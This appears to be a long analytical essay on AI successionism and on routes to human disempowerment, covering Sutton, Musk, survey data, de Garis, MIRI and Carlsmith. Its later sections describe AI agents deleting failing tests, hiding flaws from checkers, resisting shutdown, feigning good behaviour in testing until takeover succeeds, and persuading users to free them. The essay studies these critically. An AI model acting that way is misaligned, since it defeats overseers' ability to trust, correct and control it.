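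This reply does not work for every value of *v*, because the advantage of waiting stays at 0.7 while the loss from the delay grows with *v*. If a conscious machine civilisation would be worth 100 million human ones, the century's delay loses about 3, and it would be better to replace humanity at once. Waiting also gains nothing if research can never establish whether a machine is conscious. But anyone who relies on either of these points is asking people to accept extinction on the basis of a guess about how good machine lives would be, or of a question that nobody can answer.

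### If succession is inevitable

Sutton's best-known argument avoids the question of what machines are worth. He gave it to Patel in four steps:

1. No government or organisation controls the whole world, and people don't agree about how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

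He concludes that succession will happen, either "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans". The second possibility makes the conclusion much weaker than it first sounds, because a world run by augmented humans may still be a human world.

Patel accepted all four steps and the conclusion, but he denied that people should therefore be relaxed about it. He said a Russian in the early 1900s might have agreed that the tsar was ruling badly and that change was coming, and still have wanted to know what kind of change before supporting it. He likewise wants people to influence how AI develops. Even something that is certain to happen can happen sooner or later, and well or badly, which is why a patient who is sure to die one day still has a good reason to take antibiotics for pneumonia.

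Sutton's first step doesn't show that a restriction on AI would fail, so the argument doesn't establish that succession is certain either. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, without a world government. That precedent doesn't show that a restriction on AI would succeed, because AI is far more profitable than those chemicals and software is easy to hide.

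Believing that an outcome is inevitable can also help bring it about. Wright notes that when AI companies defend their race by saying an adversary will otherwise get there first, they assume that somebody will. The head of an AI laboratory who dreads extinction can hold this belief as firmly as Sutton does, and it gives them both a reason to keep building.

When Patel suggested that people should at least give AI good values, as they would their children, Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to give. He warned against feeling entitled to have things always go humanity's way because humans were here first. He also said that most people already have little influence over the world, a point echoed in the title of his interview with Faggella, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. But citizens who have little control individually can still vote out or overthrow a government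 together, and a superintelligence that resisted removal might make both impossible.

Near the end of the conversation with Patel, Sutton said that any change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, calling this "a very important point". That is hard to reconcile with the rest of his position. Torres estimates that virtually none of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth want a superintelligence to take over. This estimate isn't based on a poll, but even if a billion people were in favour, a handful of companies would be imposing succession on everyone else.

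### Musk and the biological bootloader

When Page called Musk a speciesist, Musk was on humanity's side. He had written in August 2014, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence," and added that this was unfortunately more and more probable. In April 2025 he repeated the prediction but no longer said he hoped it was wrong. The writer Ginevra Davis quotes both posts in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* (2026), and she thinks that by the second, Musk had given up after more than a decade of trying to save the human future.

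Davis also finds some awe in Musk's idea that humanity is a bootloader for superintelligence. If he is right, she writes, humans exist to bring a superintelligence into existence, and being a bootloader "is not necessarily bad". She says people often do the same for others, and gives the example of the immigrants who arrived at Ellis Island. The comparison omits what made the sacrifice worthwhile to the immigrants, who chose to go, many of them for children and grandchildren who would share in what they built. If humanity made way for machines, it might have no descendants to benefit.

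On October 4, 2026, Musk announced that he would now say "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, instead of "AI", as Pearl reports in *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). When another user pointed out that Musk had already used the term in 2014, he replied with the "biological bootloader" post, which called the spread of superintelligence "a great success condition", although he had once hoped the bootloader idea wasn't true.

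Several readers concluded that Musk wanted humans gone. Torres quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote that the world's richest man was "ready to replace humans with machines", and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who thought Musk's endgame was finally clear. Dean Ball of OpenAI took Musk to mean that people were building a successor species.

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) offers a milder reading, in which Musk recast an old warning as a possible success but remained concerned about AI safety. Just weeks earlier, he had endorsed a call for the leading laboratories to slow down, which suggests that he is not eager for machines to replace humanity.

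Musk may expect humans to go to the stars too. He once said that people must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI, according to Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*. In Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Wants to Turn AI Into a Cosmic Religion*, he predicts that a far-sighted AI "will care about increasing the birth rate and extending humanity to the stars". He has said in an interview that he is very pro-human and wants humans to be "along for the ride".

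The post doesn't settle the matter. A bootloader finishes its work and goes idle, but as Davis points out, the computer doesn't necessarily delete it. Together with his other statements, the post suggests that Musk has accepted that humans will lose control and hopes that they will survive. In the same interview, he said that he found it difficult to imagine humans being in charge once they had only 1% of the world's combined intelligence. This isn't a wish for extinction, and Marcus's reading goes beyond the evidence. But humans who survived this way would have permanently lost power over their own future, so what Musk calls a success could still be a catastrophe as defined here.

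### The people the label leaves out

Torres objects to the word "successionism" because it covers too few people. It describes those who would build independent machines that displace humans "like an invasive species let loose on an island", but leaves out those who want to become the new species themselves. Torres's examples of the second group include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has said that people must merge with machines to survive and has signed up with a company that aims to preserve his brain so that someone can digitise it. Someone who had heard only about successionists might mistake Altman for an opponent of replacement.

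In 2025, an interviewer asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that the interviewer remarked on it. He then said yes and explained that he wanted people to be able to alter their hearts and minds as well as their entire bodies. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) compares this with the ambitions of the twentieth-century eugenicists. The term "successionist" doesn't cover Thiel, because he isn't proposing to hand the world to machines, but a world full of the beings he describes might have no humans of the present kind.

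Torres prefers to call the whole movement "pro-extinctionist" and says it aims first to create or become a posthuman species and then to replace humanity with it. Some people want only to create posthumans and live beside them, but Torres expects ordinary humans to die out even then.

Torres is right that these people exist and that the usual label leaves them out. But "pro-extinctionist" confuses what people want with what Torres predicts will happen to them. People can support coexistence without wanting ordinary humans to die out, and some would presumably change their plans if Torres convinced them that this would happen. The same evidence would make no difference to Shiller, who wants that outcome. The prediction is also open to doubt, since people care for elderly parents and maintain nature reserves without expecting a profit.

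Some people who want to transform humanity come closer than others to wanting it replaced. The difference is mostly in what they think should happen to people who refuse. If everyone could refuse and still keep their land, their vote and their children, a person could upload their mind to a computer without taking anything from anyone else. But the biologist at Faggella's symposium told Samuel that only a select group of humans would make it through the transformation.

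## How people who want replacement could bring it about

The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which dates from 1991, asks people to stop having children so that the species can die out peacefully. Critch and Tsimerman name it as one of many groups that have openly called for human extinction. The movement has had no visible effect on the world's population. Wanting humanity to end has mostly been harmless so far, because the people who wanted it couldn't impose it on anyone else. Advanced AI could let those who want machines to replace humanity impose that on everyone.

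Their wish would end in catastrophe only if four things happened:

1. Enough people come to want replacement.
2. Some of them control an AI system capable of bringing it about.
3. They build the system to act for itself, or free it from human control.
4. Nobody stops them, or the system, in time.

A firm obstacle at any one of these steps would stop people who want replacement from bringing it about. The hardest thing to judge is how many people would be enough, since one well-placed group might do what a million sympathisers couldn't.

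### How common the view is

Nobody appears to have asked a representative sample of AI researchers, or of AI companies' staff, whether they want machines to replace humanity. The figures people usually quote are researchers' estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, which don't show whether they would welcome it. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

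That leaves personal impressions, such as Critch's estimate that between 1% and 10% of AI developers feel all right about human extinction. Teslo, who had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she wrote, has overheard people say that it would be acceptable for something better to replace all humans, but she doubts that the position is common. The writer Jasmine Sun, who studies AI developers much as an anthropologist would, met a man at a conference workshop who worried that humans, whom he called "the monkeys", would still be in charge after superintelligence arrived. Sun doesn't think most people in the field share his belief, according to Qureshi (2026), in *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, says that he used to hold the view and describes a "growing, but still small, chorus" of people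 who do.

These impressions all point to a minority, but they can't narrow Critch's range, which at a company with 2,000 researchers would run from 20 people (1%) to 200 (10%). Nor can anyone check whether support for replacement is growing, because there is no earlier count. Even surveys of the general public are new. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* was, to its authors' knowledge, the first large public survey on US attitudes to superintelligence.

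Headlines can make the view look more common or more extreme than the evidence in the articles suggests. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, summarises a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price about people he calls "cheerful apocalyptics". Landymore's opening says only that some industry leaders are "pretty okay with" machines subjugating, replacing or wiping out humanity, which is tolerance rather than the hope described in the headline.

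People also overestimate support for replacement when they confuse it with support for handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and a higher share inside AI companies. This is again one person's estimate, and it isn't a count of successionists. The same caution applies to an autumn 2025 poll of 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39, reported in Sharyl Attkisson's *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they'd give AI government power* (2025). In that poll, 35% supported letting an AI system control all of the world's largest militaries, and 56% opposed it. The proposal's stated goal was to reduce war casualties, so voters who said yes were presumably trying to save human lives.

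Even a benevolent AI ruler is unpopular among American adults in general. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a survey of slightly more than 2,000 people by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, in which 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI and 45% wanted no superintelligent agents to exist. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). None of these questions mentions replacement, but people who reject living under AI probably don't want it to replace them.

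Another problem with surveying AI companies is that honest answers could be embarrassing. In November 2026 Axios reported that some people at Anthropic thought sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will" to AI systems, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Williams didn't believe him. If public statements can't settle who favours a handover, they are unlikely to reveal who favours extinction, which is far less respectable. An anonymous survey would do better if it asked separately about wanting replacement, tolerating it and expecting it.

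### Why the view might spread

Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* explains how the view could spread whether or not it is true. Kulveit, an AI researcher who has also written about gradual disempowerment, starts from a conflict in the minds of people who build AI. Most of them know the basic argument that humans would struggle to stay in control of minds much more powerful than their own, yet they are working to create such minds. Almost everyone wants to see themselves as good, and that may be difficult for someone who accepts that argument and does this work.

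An engineer who fears that his work endangers his children feels what psychologists call cognitive dissonance. Successionism, the belief that machines are humanity's rightful heirs, relieves it by letting him think he is helping to create something magnificent. Kulveit lists other discomforts that the belief eases, including sadness about becoming obsolete, fear of being on the wrong side of history, and the conflict between AI risk and the usual assumption that technology makes life better.

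The ideology can form without anyone designing it. People combine ideas already in circulation, such as that humans are cruel, that speciesism is wrong and that progress is inevitable, and repeat the combinations that make them feel better. Kulveit expects the pressure to be greatest among people close to the leading laboratories and to increase as very powerful AI approaches. He also thinks AI systems could help spread milder versions of the ideology, because users may become protective of a chatbot that talks about its own consciousness and then argue for its rights.

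An engineer can also relieve this discomfort by telling himself that the risk is low, or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first. Kulveit accepts that these justifications are popular and successionism less so. His account therefore explains why some builders might find successionism attractive, but gives no reason to expect that most will.

A reader of the essay objected that the same kind of explanation could be used against any belief, including belief in AI risk. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that people are drawn to worrying about AI partly because it makes them feel they know an enormously important secret. Either this appeal and the comfort of successionism both count against the beliefs they encourage, or neither does. A convenient belief can still be true, and only examining the evidence for it can show whether it is.

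Kulveit replied that clever people can find impressive arguments for almost any conclusion about ethics or the distant future, so motives influence their conclusions more than they would in a field like plumbing. This is partly right, but forecasts of AI catastrophe also concern the future and are hard to check. Kulveit agreed that the ideas around AI risk are a somewhat strange case too.

If Kulveit is right, successionism should be more common among AI developers than among equally well-informed people who don't build AI, and many developers should adopt it after they start the work. Successionists would then tend to be concentrated where the most capable systems are. Moravec doesn't fit this account well, because he was looking forward to humanity's mechanical descendants in 1987, when robots posed little danger and there was little guilt to relieve. Shiller is a philosopher and Faggella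 a market researcher, so neither has a laboratory job to justify. A survey that recorded people's jobs and when they changed their minds could test Kulveit's account, which would be more convincing if the results matched its predictions.

### Getting control of a capable system

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to hasten the end of the world. It had thousands of members, plenty of money and several trained scientists, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people. Yet a group can have the will and the money, as Aum did, and still fall far short of the means. Someone who wants AI to replace humanity would likewise need a system far beyond what most organisations can build.

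According to Qureshi, Sun takes the private beliefs of AI researchers seriously because so few people have the technical ability to build the most advanced systems that their preferences could shape decisions affecting a whole civilisation. That is a good reason to ask what they believe, but no single researcher is in control. Training an advanced system takes a large staff and a great deal of computing power, so a researcher who wanted humanity gone would need his colleagues to cooperate, or not to notice what he was doing. Sutton, the best-known scientist who welcomes succession, doesn't run a leading AI company.

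A founder who wants replacement is better placed, because he can own a company even if 99% of its staff want humanity to survive. Page and Sergey Brin kept a majority of the votes in Google's parent company after they stopped running it in 2019, and according to Musk, Page wanted digital minds to take over. There is no public sign that Page has ever used his votes to bring that about, and employees, courts and regulators could all resist him if he tried.

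Successionists could also gain control without anyone planning it. A rich successionist might buy into a company, or an organisation might recruit from a small circle of friends until an eccentric opinion became normal among its staff. As methods spread and computing gets cheaper, more groups will be able to build what only a few can build now, which would also help successionists. Safeguards against theft and misuse by employees make it easier to keep control from them, but don't stop a chief executive who has legitimate access.

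### Letting the system act for itself

An AI freed from human control could displace humanity only if it could keep its computers running without human help and overcome the people who tried to switch it off. It would also have to pursue a goal that led it to do these things. The chess program Stockfish would go on playing chess even if it were unsupervised and had money to spend. A system that its makers had successfully trained to keep humans in charge might refuse to be freed, or report the people who tried to free it.

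Some people may free an AI because it persuaded them to. Kulveit points out that certain personas of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model known for flattery, persuaded users to give them resources, become emotionally dependent on them and campaign for AI rights. He warns that an AI can become more persuasive without becoming wiser about ethics. A far more capable system that had the goal of being freed would have strong reason to seem like a worthy successor, and its admirers would struggle to tell whether it really was one.

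Sympathisers in public office could also hand over power gradually, by giving AI systems legal rights to own property and to continue operating. Public opinion would be an obstacle, since 72% of Americans in the Blue Rose survey opposed legal rights for AI. A laboratory could also take less care. Suppose its head thinks that a new system has a 20% chance of wiping out humanity. If she considers a future without humans worthless, releasing the system carries an expected loss of 20% of the future's value. If she thinks a future with machines instead would be 90% as good, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. Even if she has never decided to replace humanity, a year of extra safety work would then seem only a tenth as valuable to her.

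Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a similar charge in *Suicidal Compassion*, an essay for AI Frontiers. He warns that utilitarians at AI companies, who imagine a universe full of blissful AIs, might risk human extinction to achieve it. Taking such a risk seems likelier than a plot, since it requires no conspiracy and the person can sincerely deny wanting anyone dead. Such cases are also much harder to count, because the person's attitude helped to cause the catastrophe only if someone who put no value on a machine future would have waited to release the system. A founder racing a competitor might have released it even without that attitude.

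### Whether a few would be enough

If any one of several groups could act alone, most of them can be trustworthy and the danger may still be large. Let there be *n* groups, and let *p* be the probability that a given group tries to replace humanity and succeeds within some period. If the groups are independent, the probability that none of them does so is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability that at least one does is therefore

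1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 20 groups each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem called the unilateralist's curse. When anyone in a group can act without the others' consent, the decision tends to fall to whoever most overestimates the benefits.

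The 2% value for *p* is invented, and *p* is the hardest part of the estimate. For a group to bring about replacement, its leaders must want it, they must act on that wish, and the attempt must succeed. If 5% of groups have such leaders, 20% of those leaders act, and 10% of the attempts succeed, *p* is 0.1%. With twenty groups, the total risk is then about 2%, which is still serious but far below 33%.

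The groups' chances of success are also probably not independent. AI laboratories hire each other's staff, read the same essays and operate under some of the same laws. Suppose there is a 10% chance that successionism spreads through the industry, making *p* 20% for every group, and a 90% chance that it does not, making *p* zero. The average is still 2%, but the probability that at least one group succeeds is now 0.1 × (1 − 0.8^20), or about 10%. A failed attempt by one group would also affect the other groups' chances, because it would put everyone else on guard.

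The groups are also unlikely to be equally capable. If only three of the twenty could build a strong enough system, the combined probability falls to about 6%. A group that lagged behind would also have to defeat defenders with better AI. But if the 2% applies to each year, and the years are also independent, the combined probability for three groups rises to about 45% over ten years. Reducing the number of capable groups therefore helps less than it first appears to if the remaining ones stay dangerous for decades.

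### Opposition, and de Garis's war

Nearly everyone would have a reason to stop an attempt to replace humanity. Colleagues could refuse to take part or alert the authorities, governments could seize the computers, and rival companies could turn their own AI systems against the system that had escaped. In the Blue Rose survey, 58% of people said they would press a button to stop AI from advancing. But opposition works only if people with the power to act find out while the system is still weak enough to stop.

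Successionists have so far been fairly easy to identify because they give talks and hold symposia. If employers fired everyone who expressed sympathy for the idea, they might mostly teach others to hide their views, and public debate would then give less warning. Watching what people do with powerful systems avoids this problem, and it would also catch someone who was reckless for a different reason.

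Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist, spent years trying to build artificial brains. In his book *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that opposition to "artilects", his word for godlike artificial intellects, would lead to war in the later part of this century. He called the people who want to build them Cosmists and those who want to forbid them Terrans. He counted himself a Cosmist, though an uneasy one.

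De Garis reasoned that the Terrans would see the artilects as a threat to humanity, and so would be willing to kill many Cosmists to prevent it. The Terrans would have to strike before the machines became too powerful to defeat. The Cosmists would foresee this and arm themselves. He expected a war fought with late twenty-first-century weapons to kill billions of people.

In such a war, people who wanted replacement could cause a disaster without building a successor. The Terrans might do most of the killing, although they would be fighting for humanity's survival. If the Terrans won and the survivors rebuilt, the war would be among the worst events in history but not a catastrophe in the sense used here.

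De Garis's forecast also requires two sides strong enough to fight. If opinion elsewhere resembles opinion in the United States, the Cosmists would be a small minority without an army, and the police could deal with them. A war becomes plausible if a powerful state protects the builders. But its government would probably do so for wealth or military advantage, and few of the soldiers would care about creating a successor to humanity. Gradual progress would also weaken the argument for striking first, because there might be no obvious last chance to do so. De Garis was writing about a time several decades away, so the absence of a war in 2026 is only weak evidence against his forecast.

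### The successionists' own need for alignment

Many advocates of replacement would accept only machines with certain traits. Faggella's successor has to be conscious, Shiller's has to live better than people do, and Moravec's has to share human values. They would have to give a system those traits and make sure it kept them as it grew more powerful. This is the alignment problem with a different goal, and it is no easier for a successionist who wants to fill the galaxy with joy than for a company that wants its AI to protect people.

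If alignment failed, a plan to replace humanity with a worthy successor would fail too, and its failure wouldn't save anyone else. People who want such a successor should therefore want, for now, much the same research as people who want humanity to survive.

Kulveit points out that advocates of succession often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then behave as if they had shown that the kinds "likely to happen if we don't prevent them are good". A person can accept the first claim without accepting the second, which is much bolder. Kulveit allows that a wiser future humanity might choose some sort of handover, but thinks people should become wiser first.

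This weak point doesn't apply to everyone. Someone who, like Sutton, doubts that there are any universal values to give the machines may accept whatever values they turn out to have, and then has no alignment problem to solve. Replacement would then take fewer steps, but the argument for it is much weaker, because it means approving of the outcome before knowing what it is.

Better alignment methods would also remove the reason some people who want humanity replaced hold back. If they make an AI system, alignment gives them a reliable way to carry out the replacement. Research that makes accidents less likely can therefore make deliberate replacement more practical, unless someone also controls who may use the most powerful systems and for what.

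## How a catastrophe could happen that nobody wanted

A company that wants its AI to protect people could still build a machine that pursues a goal nobody chose, as could a successionist who failed at alignment. People make decisions at every step toward that outcome, starting with how engineers train AI, but they could make all of them while hoping that humanity survives.

### Training doesn't write in a goal

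A modern AI system is a network with billions of adjustable numbers that start out more or less random. Engineers give the network a task, score its answer, and run an algorithm that nudges each number in the direction that would have raised the score. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network does the tasks well, even though nobody has typed in a goal.

MIRI says developers grow AI systems rather than design them. It quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, comparing designing a learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution. People understand the algorithm well but understand much less about the network it produces.

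The human choice at this step is the decision by companies to use the method. It is an ordinary engineering decision, because no other method has produced systems nearly as capable. MIRI thinks safer methods are possible in principle but doesn't expect anyone to have them soon.

### How a system can learn the wrong goal

Suppose a company trains an agent to write software and rewards it whenever its program passes a set of automatic tests. The company wants working software, but an agent that deletes the tests it can't pass also gets the reward. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means earning a high score by meeting the literal terms of the reward but not its purpose. A commenter on MIRI's essay complained that one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models was doing this.

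The company can protect the test files and train the agent again. Suppose this works, and in each of the next 10,000 training tasks, any program that passes the tests is also one the customer wants. The agent might learn to serve the customer, to make tests pass, or to get its work past whoever is checking. An agent with any of these goals would get full marks on every task, so the engineers can't tell from the scores which goal it has learned.

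Later, the agent writes a program with a flaw that no test or reviewer would catch. It reports the flaw if its goal is to serve the customer, but keeps quiet if its goal is to get past the checker. In the second case, the agent has kept all its skill in the new situation but is pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only during training. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and unlike specification gaming, it can happen even when the reward was right every time.

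MIRI gives the example of evolution, which selected human ancestors only for passing on their genes but produced creatures who like sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. The comparison is imperfect, as MIRI partly concedes, because engineers' methods are much less random than natural selection. Engineers can also quickly train against an unwanted habit, but only if they notice it.

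In this scenario, people decide when to stop checking the AI, but nobody chooses to give it the wrong goal. If the managers sincerely think they have checked enough, stopping is an ordinary decision too.

### Why most goals make power useful

Drivers heading for different cities all need fuel, which is an instrumental goal because they seek it only to reach their destinations. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same few instrumental ones, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation.

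If the coding agent's goal is to finish a large project by December, being switched off in November would stop it from finishing, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it doesn't fear death. More computers would make it more likely to succeed. Changing its goal would also be an obstacle, as MIRI points out, because the agent would stop working on the old one.

People would be among the obstacles to a superintelligence's goal, because they use land, sunlight and energy that could serve it, and they might build a rival superintelligence with a different goal. A superintelligence might also kill people without treating them as a threat, if its factories grew so fast that the waste heat made the planet uninhabitable. MIRI compares this to how builders treat crabgrass on a construction site.

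Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, objects that writers have defined instrumental convergence too vaguely for it to predict much, and that on its clearest reading it is a poor guide to how AI behaves. Arepo also points out an unstated assumption that an AI must optimise, which means pushing the world toward whatever state is best for its goal. But an agent whose only goal is to book a flight can book it and stop.

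A system that settles for good enough has little use for a whole planet, which is a fair criticism of the claim that almost any AI would seize power. But companies want agents that take on larger and longer tasks, and an unintended catastrophe needs only one sufficiently powerful system with an open-ended goal. The choice people make is to give such a system long tasks and the access to carry them out. MIRI notes that a superintelligence buried deep underground with no network connection could be harmless, but it would also be useless, so nobody would pay to build it.

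### Good behaviour before release

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists situational awareness as a precondition for the danger, meaning that a system can recognise that it is an AI and tell whether it is in training or in use. Such a system may behave differently in training than in use.

Let *p* be the probability that an AI system's attempt to take control would succeed. Let *b* be how much of its goal the system could achieve by continuing to obey, as a fraction of what it could achieve with full control. If a failed attempt would leave it with nothing, attempting is worth *p* and obeying is worth *b*, so a system that compared the two would obey as long as *p* was less than *b*. If *b* were 0.2, it would obey until its chance of success passed 20%. In a laboratory test *p* is close to zero, so even a badly misaligned system would have reason to behave.

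Good test results can therefore mean very little unless the tests catch unsafe systems that are trying to pass. Suppose engineers think a new system is equally likely to be safe or to be waiting for a chance to do harm. If both kinds would pass the tests, a pass leaves the odds at 50–50. If safe systems always pass but the tests catch 90% of those that are waiting, a pass lowers the probability that the system is waiting to 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%.

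Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that this kind of deception also requires fairly specific conditions. The system must have a goal that reaches beyond its training, gain enough from release to make the pretence worthwhile, and avoid detection by people who are looking for it. But the pretence needn't end at release. A system might behave well for years, until other failures had disrupted society so badly that its chances of success improved.

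Such a system would also need to be able to overcome human efforts to control it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of making humanity lose control. The article lists what they would have to get much better at: long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. AI companies are deliberately improving long-term planning because customers want agents that can do it.

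The human choice is to release the system or to rely on it inside the company. People might do this innocently because they trust their tests, or knowingly take a risk despite suspecting that the tests are worthless. The system would behave the same way afterwards in either case.

### If the builder's intentions barely matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, give the argument its most uncompromising form in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In an essay written independently of the book, MIRI's staff use nearly the same sentence as its title, and add that this holds whether the builder is a private company or a military, a democracy or a dictatorship.

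Intentions barely matter on this view because nobody yet knows how to put them into the machine. They affect only whether somebody builds it.

The argument also depends on the machine winning. MIRI asks readers to imagine, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think 10,000 times faster than people do. Each would do about two centuries' worth of thinking a week. MIRI grants that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to find ways to need fewer. Some optimists hope that such a nation would prefer to trade with humans, since even a stronger party can gain from trade. MIRI answers that once people had cars, they stopped feeding and housing horses in exchange for work, and turned the surplus horses into glue.

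MIRI's certainty rests mostly on the claim that developers get only one real try. They can study weak systems as long as they like, but eventually somebody will run a system that could take over, and a mistake at that point is fatal. A commenter defending this claim under MIRI's essay compared the problem to raising a dragon in a city. What people learn from a harmless baby dragon has to carry over perfectly to an adult that can defeat the army, whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade.

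A critic replied that lessons often carry over to new conditions, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so anyone who says that these lessons won't has to explain what will be different. The critic granted that it would be a serious difference if a system were working against its makers, because the problems it let them see would depend on whether it could already win. But if systems aren't working against their makers before they can take over, the critic saw no particular reason for safety methods to start failing as soon as takeover becomes possible. Another sceptic thought that several years with AI systems of roughly human ability would make a takeover about three times less likely.

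In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith criticises one of the book's central arguments, that an AI's strange motives would lead to disaster. He argues that an AI with alien motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. A taxi driver doesn't have to share his passenger's love of opera to get her to the opera house. Carlsmith wrote the essay before he joined Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

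These objections are reasons to doubt that a catastrophe is nearly certain. They give no reason to think an unintended one is impossible, and the critics in these exchanges don't say it is.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith's 2021 report makes the argument more cautiously. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power would affect those plans. Carlsmith divides the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. The table shows his figures, with an added column for what people have to do for each premise to hold.

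| Premise | Probability, given those above | Running product | What people have to do |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | Fund and carry out the research |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Want useful agents |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 20.8% | Nothing |
| Some released systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Release them |
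| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | Fail to stop them |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Nothing |

Carlsmith's result is therefore about 5%. In May 2022 he added that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Under the definition used here, permanent disempowerment is a catastrophe whatever the machines do next, so his last premise is unnecessary, and without it the original figure would be 5.4%. He included the premise because someone might expect the machines to create a good future. He doubts they would, since a program built to lose at chess wouldn't discover as it got smarter that it ought to win.

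The first two premises are much safer to assume now than in 2021. Alexander (2026) mentions in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and companies are competing to sell agents. Treating both premises as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other figures gives 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4, or about 10%.

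Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on the exact numbers. His result ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high guesses for each premise, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He suspects that discussing the subject mostly with people who are also worried about it has influenced him.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps also tends to produce a small number, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith asks what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, when he could have asked what must go right for humanity to reach lasting safety. If safety takes five successes, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance of reaching it is only 33%. Carlsmith had already argued that a forecast with fewer steps can hide how many things have to happen.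 He also says that his figure is a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe, because one could happen even if some of his six premises are false.

None of Carlsmith's premises mentions anyone who wants humanity replaced, though they allow for such a person to be among those who release an unsafe system. He thinks some developers will release unsafe systems because they misjudge them, and others will knowingly take the risk because of competition or because other people would bear most of the harm. He doesn't say how much of his 5% estimate comes from each group.

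### Whether someone has to build in a drive to dominate

Steven Pinker's best-known objection would rule out most of this. In a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued similarly in "Don't Fear the Terminator" (2019) that evolution gave social animals a drive to dominate because rank helped them survive and breed. Machines didn't evolve that way, they argued, so they won't have this drive unless somebody builds it in.

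If Pinker's objection is right, an AI takeover requires a person who built in the drive. This comes close to the necessity claim but doesn't establish it. A general who wanted to win a war might order a system that was relentless about winning, yet he might be horrified to see humanity replaced. To establish the necessity claim, one would also have to show that only successionists would ever build such a system.

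Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* replied that Pinker had overlooked instrumental convergence. An agent can seek power without enjoying it. A woman who hates politics may still run for the town council if that is the only way to stop a road through her garden. Likewise, a machine could resist shutdown simply because it can't finish its work while off.

Pinker could answer that nobody would build a machine with only one goal, because engineers give their products many limits, and that a system whose goals included stopping when told would stop. A system that really had that goal would stop, but his answer assumes that developers get the goals they aim for, and the argument from training is that they can't count on this.

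A catastrophe doesn't require an AI system to misunderstand what people want. The system could understand and still not try to help, just as a tax inspector can understand exactly what a smuggler wants without trying to help him get it. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker also doubted that a system could be brilliant enough to take over the world and stupid enough to misunderstand what people wanted, but that objection doesn't apply to a system that understands people and isn't trying to help them.

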